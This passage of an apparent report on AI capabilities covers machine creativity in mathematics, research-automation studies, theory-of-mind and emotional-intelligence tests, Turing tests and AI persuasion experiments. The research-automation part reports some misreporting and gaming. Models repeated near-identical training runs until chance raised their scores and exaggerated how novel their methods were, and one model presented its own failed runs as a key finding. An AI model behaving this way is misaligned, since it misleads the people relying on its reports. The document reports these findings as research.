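A poor judge with a million candidates does slightly worse than a perfect judge with four, whose expected advantage is 1.03. More computing power produces more candidates, but m(N) grows very slowly, so better judgement usually helps far more. In practice, the loop can do even worse than the table suggests, because it may find candidates that score well only because of the judge's particular mistakes.

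This helps explain why the clearest evidence of machine creativity in 2026 comes from mathematics, where a proof checker can verify results without error.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Carefully scaled square grids give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

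In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. It found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs one unit apart, where ε is a positive constant. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. An ε this small makes no difference to any set of points that anyone could draw, but it refutes the conjecture because it does not shrink as n grows.

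The construction generalises Erdős's grid, in which each point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes to produce equal distances, whereas the model fixed the primes and used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them to design error-correcting codes, but applying them to this problem was new.

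Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that people missed it because any single larger number system gives essentially the same result as Erdős's original one, so there was no sign that changing the system would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had once looked for a counterexample and considered letting the systems grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts are hard to follow and often fail.

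This is mainly combinational creativity, because it brings deep number theory into a problem about points in a plane. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Arul Shankar, also one of the nine, thinks the result shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Both can be right, because a combination of old tools can still be an original idea.

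The model also had the advantage of persistence. Shankar notes that most of its written reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, although nearly all experts believed the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. But without that proof they had no particular reason to try. Wood adds that one success doesn't show how often AI has offered a wrong proof.

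### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn each list of n complex numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture held that a single inverse map then undoes it everywhere.

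In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it by computer. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map has three parts:

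- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. A reader can check this by hand.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. He points out that the determinant of a map of this degree could have up to 1,330 terms, and all but the constant one must vanish, which gives 1,329 equations. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three parts have only 360 between them with which to satisfy those equations.

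Mathematicians have since explained the map in geometric terms. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three starting pairs give the same product. But near a pair with no root in common, a small change to the product determines exactly how the pair changed. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, which is the behaviour a counterexample needs. The last step cuts this down to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why that works.

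The counterexample itself is exploratory because it lies in a space of polynomial maps that mathematicians had defined long before, and nobody had to change the rules to write it down. Tao's argument shows that the search was not blind, so it must have drawn on some understanding of which maps were promising. The later explanation looks combinational, but it isn't evidence of how Fable found the counterexample.

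### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Strassen's trick for 2×2 matrices also speeds up the multiplication of large ones, because each large matrix can be treated as four blocks. Doubling the size multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the number of steps for n×n matrices grows as n^2.81 rather than n³ (log₂ 7 is about 2.81). The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected ω to be 2.

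OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the proof. The faster method, released in October, came from studying how polynomial multiplication behaves within a theory that Strassen created. Several groups then re-proved or extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

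The November paper proved that no method can do better. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each, its bound is 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the textbook method uses a trillion multiplications.

To prove the lower bound, the paper assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated compression would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. The proof gives each tensor (a table of numbers with several indices) a value that behaves like a distance. The critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which produces the ratio 9/4.

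The October method is largely combinational, because it puts an existing theory to a new use. The November proof comes closer than the other results to transformational creativity, because it introduces an unfamiliar way of measuring the objects involved and uses it to settle a question on which older methods had made little progress. An unexpected answer alone would not make the proof transformational, since an ordinary calculation can also surprise people.

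### Signs of narrowness

Evidence from outside mathematics is less impressive. Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program measures how far apart their meanings are. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2024) compared language models with 100,000 people on this task. The best models beat the average person but not the most creative people.

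The models in that comparison are now old, and the task measures only half of creativity. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably score well without producing any valuable ideas.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested value more directly in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In earlier work, expert reviewers had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from one of these two sources and writing a short paper about it. Reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Ratings for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

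This is strong evidence that readers' first impressions of research ideas are unreliable. It is weaker evidence about current AI, since the ideas came from a model released in 2024.

A second concern is that models tend to produce the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. This similarity would weaken any search for ideas, much as shared mistakes weaken a group of identical copies.

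Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the case less clear. Several kinds of analysis contradicted the original paper's leading example, that metaphors about time fell into two clusters. The original paper had also used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, but two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after a fairer comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. At least part of the sameness therefore reflects how the models tend to answer rather than a limit on what they can do.

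Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested newer models on open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way to train AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

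OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying methods it already had. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models that had probably read the human paper still failed to match its results, so the models were limited in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them.

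*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's everyday work and found that they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. For example, GPT-6 Astra set one limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six recent models covered by the next version of this test met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so generating more of it wouldn't help them much.

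Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for his readers. On the first try, it produced a video with a twist ending. Mollick judged the video to be at about the level of a human expert. This is one person's opinion of one video, but it suggests that the weakness in research doesn't extend to every kind of creative work.

### Search plus judgement, or a further ability?

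If creativity is only search combined with judgement, it doesn't need its own dimension. Generating good candidates would fall under quality of thought, running many attempts would fall under speed and number of copies, and choosing between them would fall under knowledge of the field. Google DeepMind's researchers left creativity off their list of faculties partly for a similar reason. Boden's view also suggests this, since she thought AI could model all three kinds of creativity.

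The alternative view is that exploration and combination are search, but transformation is more than search because it creates a new space instead of searching an existing one. One reply is that changing the rules is also a search, among possible sets of rules, so transformation differs from the other two only in the size of the space searched.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, offers a way to make that difference precise. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

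2ᵏ + t

because an expert without hints could try every sequence of k bits. Each extra bit doubles the search. Twenty bits give about a million sequences, which a computer might manage, while 100 bits give more than 10³⁰.

Gowers suggests three hints for an expert working on the unit distance problem: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. He suspects that the full list is fairly short, but he thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem needed much longer hints because it brought in several surprising ideas.

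Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample through luck and persistence. A proof would probably have required a major new idea. The lower bound for matrix multiplication, which came six months later, is much closer to the kind of result that would have worried him. It is hard to see how a system could have reached it with only a few generic hints.

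That proof also exposes a problem with Boden's test. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs by fixed logical rules. If those are the relevant rules, no proof that Lean accepts can be transformational, which excludes most of the great advances in mathematics. If the relevant rules are instead the habits and concepts of mathematicians, transformation is a matter of degree, and there is probably no sharp boundary between it and exploration.

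The evidence so far fits the view that creativity is search plus judgement better than the view that it needs a separate power of transformation. But judgement includes both recognising a correct answer, which a proof checker can do, and recognising that an unfinished idea is worth developing, which models do much less well in Epoch's tests. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, about 60 years before it became essential to the theory of gravity, so anyone who had judged it in 1855 by its uses in physics would have discarded it.

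Creativity is a different concept from problem solving, even if no special faculty produces it. A system could be excellent at solving the problems people give it but poor at spotting promising ideas of its own. This would matter in practice because such a system would depend on people to choose its research.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test of deeper creativity. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. This test is fairer than expecting a model limited to pre-Newtonian science to derive the theory, as in Genewein and colleagues' example. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, Riemann's geometry and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein had also realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity.

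A failure might reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of creativity, since far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models. A success could be misleading if the training data contained later knowledge, for example in a modern preface to an old book. Even a genuine success might be combinational, since Einstein, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, combined his own physical ideas with Riemann's existing mathematics.

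The wording of the question also matters. A request for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity contains a valuable hint, because choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement. Gowers's measure suggests a better way to score the test, which is to start with no hints and count how many the system needs. A system that has to be told that space is curved has shown much less creativity than one that decides for itself that gravity needs a new theory.

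## Social and emotional understanding

Dealing with people takes two abilities: working out what they believe, want and feel, and changing what they think and do. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike combined the two in 1920, when he defined social intelligence as the ability to "understand and manage men and women and boys and girls". Google DeepMind's social cognition faculty and the OECD's social scale still combine them.

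Someone can be good at reading people without being good at influencing them, or the reverse. A nurse may see that a patient is frightened but not know how to calm them, while a copywriter can write an advertisement that influences millions of strangers. A high score for reading people is therefore only indirect evidence of the ability to influence them.

### What it means to understand someone

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The term comes from a 1978 article about whether chimpanzees have it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid test. The other person's state of mind must differ from the test-taker's, or the test-taker could just report their own beliefs. The test must also rule out getting the right answer by some simpler process, which is much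 harder to guarantee.

Emotional intelligence is the ability to deal with one's own and other people's emotions. Some psychologists treat it as a personality trait, but John Mayer and Peter Salovey treat it as a set of mental abilities. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the four branches of the model that Mayer and Salovey developed with David Caruso: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them, and managing them. Tests of these abilities can have right and wrong answers, whereas questionnaires in which people rate their own sensitivity mostly measure their opinion of themselves.

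Empathy also has two meanings. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing or caring about that feeling. A con artist who preys on lonely people needs a lot of cognitive empathy and very little affective empathy. Written tests measure only the cognitive kind, so a system could score highly without caring about people.

### One story and a small change to it

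The best-known tests of theory of mind use stories about false beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical one, in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label. A test-taker who is asked what this person thinks is in the bag should answer "chocolate", which requires keeping the person's belief separate from what is actually in the bag.

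In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories that removed the false belief. In one version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and should believe the bag contains popcorn, whatever the label says. GPT-3.5 passed the original stories but failed many of the altered ones.

A model that passes the first version and fails the second may have learned only that people in such stories believe the label. That rule works for every standard version, regardless of what the person can see. Alternatively, the model might reason well about beliefs but fail to work out that people can see through a transparent bag, which is a fact about objects rather than minds. A follow-up question about what the person can see would help distinguish these explanations. If the model answers that the person can see popcorn but believes the bag contains chocolate, the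 fault is in its reasoning about minds.

### Real competence or familiar material?

The early results depended heavily on the test. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, performing at the level of a nine-year-old child. In his 2024 study, the stronger GPT-4 performed at the level of a six-year-old on 40 tasks written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. Other researchers reported that year that GPT-4 matched adults on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony.

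Researchers still disagree about what such scores mean. Some think they show real competence, because a model can learn how beliefs and feelings work from the enormous amount people have written about them. If so, models should do well on newly written stories, notice when a small change reverses the answer, and apply their understanding in live interaction.

Sceptics think that models do well on written tests of social understanding because the material is familiar, and that these tests leave out timing, faces, groups and long relationships. If they are right, scores should drop when someone alters a story, and drop further when a model has to speak or join a group. The sceptics could be wrong about familiarity but right about what the tests leave out, since a model could understand every written story and still do badly in a live group conversation.

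### How newer models handle altered stories

De Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and a small version of Grok. All four were close to perfect on standard stories about false beliefs, lies, jokes and misunderstandings. The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because the models might have seen his originals in training.

The four models together earned 89% of the available points on altered stories about mislabelled containers, much more than the sceptics would predict. They earned only 6% on altered stories about moved objects in which the containers were transparent or the object lay on top of something instead of inside it.

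In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, so he should go straight to the suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

This error seems to come from following a familiar plot and ignoring the details. De Haan and colleagues instead attribute it to the difficulty of picturing the room, since the change is obvious only to someone who imagines the scene. Both explanations may be right, because a model that has recognised a standard puzzle is less likely to check where everything is.

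Some failures were easier to correct. In another story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but when the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. It may have understood the story and answered carelessly, or it may have taken the question as a hint that its answer was wrong. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

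Newer models also avoid a common human error. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone else will look there, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes an experiment in which GPT-5 assigned about 100% probability to the container that matched the character's belief, in every condition. The older GPT-4o assigned it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

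Evidence from inside the models fits neither view exactly. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) mainly studied a model with 14 billion parameters. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond in the same way to an out-of-date photograph, which involves nobody's beliefs, and to tasks without natural language. A model that had only memorised stories would not need such a general mechanism. However, the mechanism isn't specific to minds, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has one that is.

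*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) compared 41 openly available models. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character knows, but statistical patterns in language did not fully explain this sensitivity in people, according to the summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). Models seem to learn a good deal about other minds from text, though perhaps not everything that people use.

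### Beliefs about beliefs

Social life often depends on what one person thinks another person thinks. Researchers call "Ben thinks the cake is in the box" a first-order belief and "Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is in the box" a second-order belief. Each additional person in the chain adds another order.

A question can mention four people's beliefs without being hard. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone put a cake in a box, and each sees the others watching, then every question about where one of them thinks another believes the cake is has the same answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many different events someone needs to know about to settle each successive layer of a question. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an older test, required four different events.

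You et al. wrote new questions in which every layer depends on a different event. The table shows the percentage of these questions that models answered correctly without extended reasoning. The average covers GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Order of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 74% |
| Second | 62% | 45% |
| Third | 59% | 44% |
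| Fourth | 33% | 20% |
| Fifth | 36% | 22% |

With extended reasoning, the models' average score rose to about 60% on fourth-order questions and 58% on fifth-order ones. In a small pilot study with three stories, people got about 9% of these two kinds of question right, but they couldn't reread the stories while answering. The models could refer to the text throughout, so the comparison is weak evidence of who understands people better.

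In a closer study of two openly available models, at least half of the wrong answers to fourth-order questions were correct answers to a question with fewer layers. You et al. then had models list only who had seen or heard what, and used an ordinary computer program to do the rest. Even for models already using extended reasoning, this raised accuracy to 83% on fourth-order questions and 86% on fifth-order ones. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of who knows what, which matters for following a complicated plot but is only a small part of understanding a friend.

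### Emotional intelligence tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six language models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, on five established tests. Each model took each test ten times. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about the best way to handle an emotion.

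The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. All six did better than the human average on all five tests. But the human figure comes from the studies that originally validated the tests, whose participants were mostly students and university staff. In a later part of the project, 467 British and American adults took the original tests, including two in a shortened form, and averaged 62%.

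| Test | Six models | Original human samples | New human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions | 78% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| Understanding emotions | 78% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| Recognising mixed emotions | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| **Average** | **81%** | **56%** | **62%** |

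The new samples reduce the gap from 25 points to about 19, which is still large. The models might have seen the questions in training, since the full lists for the first three tests are online. But copyright protects the questions about regulating one's own emotions, and the models had their largest lead over the new participants on those questions. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

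A different explanation is the format of that test. People choose the thoughts they would have in a situation, such as a boss complaining after they finish a difficult project. Someone who would brood about the unfairness may honestly say so and lose points. A model has no boss and can pick the healthiest answers. The human score therefore reflects people's habits as well as their knowledge.

The scoring may also favour the models, because the test developers took the correct answers from expert judgement or psychological theory, and the models were trained on a great deal of both. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions, and the evidence supports this conclusion. The researchers used only written questions and left out a part of one test that measures how well people recognise emotions from nonverbal cues.

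Lv and colleagues wrote 480 new questions in Chinese and English and gave them to nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 64% in Chinese, and scored 57% in English. Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. GPT-5 recognised 60% of apparent emotions in English but only 32% of hidden ones. In one example, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague coolly asks for specific suggestions. Most models interpreted the reply as hurt feelings, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction.

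Models that scored high on these questions weren't always good at emotional conversation. When Lv and colleagues compared nine models' replies in pairs, GPT-5 came last in Chinese and eighth in English, despite its high scores for recognising emotions. Kimi K2 came first in English with a lower recognition score. GPT-5 gave a woman whose husband had forgotten their anniversary brief sympathy and then a list of communication strategies.

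This result favours the sceptics' view that written tests leave out much of social skill. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 couldn't have replied more warmly, since its developers may have trained it to offer solutions. A fairer test would first ask each model just to listen.

### Games against an opponent

In a game, a player has to choose moves based on an understanding of the opponent and respond when the opponent adapts. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two such games.

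In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that predicted how they would react to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned much less. Telling GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, roughly the human level. GPT-4.1 could reason about its opponent but didn't do so unless told to.

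The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters replacing the names of the moves. The opponents reasoned about the other player to three different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to match theirs and did better than people.

Memory of familiar stories does not easily explain these results, because the right move depended on what the opponent had just done. But the human players had only three or four seconds per move, while GPT-5 had no time limit. The opponents were also programs with fixed rules, which are much easier to model than a real employer.

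### Passing for human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of this kind, with students and paid online participants as judges. In each game, the judge messaged the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes.

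The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. It had been told to act like a quiet 19-year-old who is interested in internet culture and usually replies in fewer than five words. When it didn't have this persona, the judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

The test was largely social. Judges asked about opinions, emotions, humour or personal experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. But very short replies give a judge little evidence, and nobody checked whether GPT-4.5 had understood the judge's feelings or intentions. Jones and Bergen respond that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because a model wins only by seeming more human than a real person. The result is good evidence of skilful imitation, which probably requires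 some understanding of what people expect, but the test can't measure how much.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, where the researchers expected imitation to be harder. Across 36 games, the judges' final decisions were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model met the standard for passing that the researchers had set in advance. However, with so few games, the result is also compatible with judges who can identify the human about two-thirds of the time.

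### Negotiations, groups and voices

Negotiators need to work out what the other side wants. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained with one another. Warmth was crucial to success. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they reached, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found a similar advantage for "nice" strategies in an earlier tournament of computer programs.

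Social style matters even when no people are present. But this is weak evidence that agents can understand people, since every opponent was a language model and the entrants had decided how warm their agents should be. Developers usually train models to be agreeable, so warmth may work better on a model than on a person selling a house.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested conversations among groups rather than pairs. In it, 251 people compared real online discussions with ones written by GPT-4o or Llama 3, and they identified the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even these older models could write a fairly convincing group conversation. Joining one is harder, because the model doesn't control what the other members say.

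The gap was much larger in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 judgements from listeners who heard recorded conversations and decided whether one speaker was a person or a machine. Listeners took the nine voice systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. The systems came close to people in following the conversation and remembering what the other speaker had said. They were weaker in rhythm, stress and emotional expression, and their manner was assistant-like.

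This is what the sceptics would predict about timing and tone of voice. But the systems date from 2025, and the test measured how they sounded more than how well they understood the other speaker. A system could detect subtle signs of emotion in someone's voice and still reply in a flat tone.

These experiments test long relationships less than any other part of social life. A Turing test lasted five minutes, and most of the spoken conversations with machines lasted less than one. Close friends notice changes over months, for example when someone who used to joke about work stops mentioning it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, so it could have understood a stranger's remark and still missed such a change.

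## Persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A doctor who uses accurate facts to convince a patient to get vaccinated is not manipulating them, while a salesman who invents a deadline to make a sale is. Most experiments on AI measure only how much people's beliefs or behavior change, so they don't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

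### How researchers measure influence

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers randomly assign them to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control group that chats about something unrelated. The control group is needed because opinions can shift without persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, notes that merely explaining a belief can make people reflect on it or notice gaps in their understanding.

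Suppose all three groups initially give a housing policy an average rating of 40. Afterwards the average is 54 for those who talked to an AI, 49 for those who talked to a person, and 41 for the control group. The AI's effect is 14 − 1 = 13 percentage points and the human's is 9 − 1 = 8, so the AI's effect is 5 points larger.

These are points on a scale of agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. An average effect of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved 52 points and the rest didn't move. To find out how much of the effect lasts, researchers ask the same question again weeks or months later.

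### AI against expert persuaders

A lead over people means little if those people are unskilled or have no reason to try. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited much stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four preregistered experiments (with plans published before data collection) included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

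The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to provide facts and evidence.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

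The debaters chose the policy questions, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. Debaters and tournament performers also earned a bonus of roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, which rose with their success relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Top prize | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £12 | £10 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
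| Professional canvassers | £140 | £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | £24 | £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | £1,000 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Each of their leads over the human groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, the person with the largest estimated effect, a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI average.

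Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. In a joint analysis of the first two experiments, the AI's estimated lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

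### Why the AI was ahead

The researchers attribute AI's persuasive advantage to the greater amount of information it delivers. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote about 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

The second experiment included an AI that had to write at human speed, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

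The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

The experiment is strong evidence that length and speed together caused the lead. It is weaker evidence that factual claims in particular caused it, because slowing the AI changed other things too. People's ratings of its arguments and of what they had learned fell by about 12 points, but their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt also fell, by 6 to 7 points. Fast, long messages may also give people less chance to think of objections.

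When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it persuaded about as well as the best-prepared people. Its advantage in these experiments therefore came mainly from its speed, which doesn't require a superhuman understanding of people.

### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment used real money because changing a rating costs nothing. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

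In September 2026 the researchers asked people from all four experiments to answer again. For the policy questions, five to ten months had passed, and 2,782 people responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

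The remaining 1.9 points suggest that people weren't just being polite to the researchers. But about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared, so a single conversation would matter most just before a decision, such as a vote or a purchase.

### Truth, deception and repeated contact

Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether persuasion left people better informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

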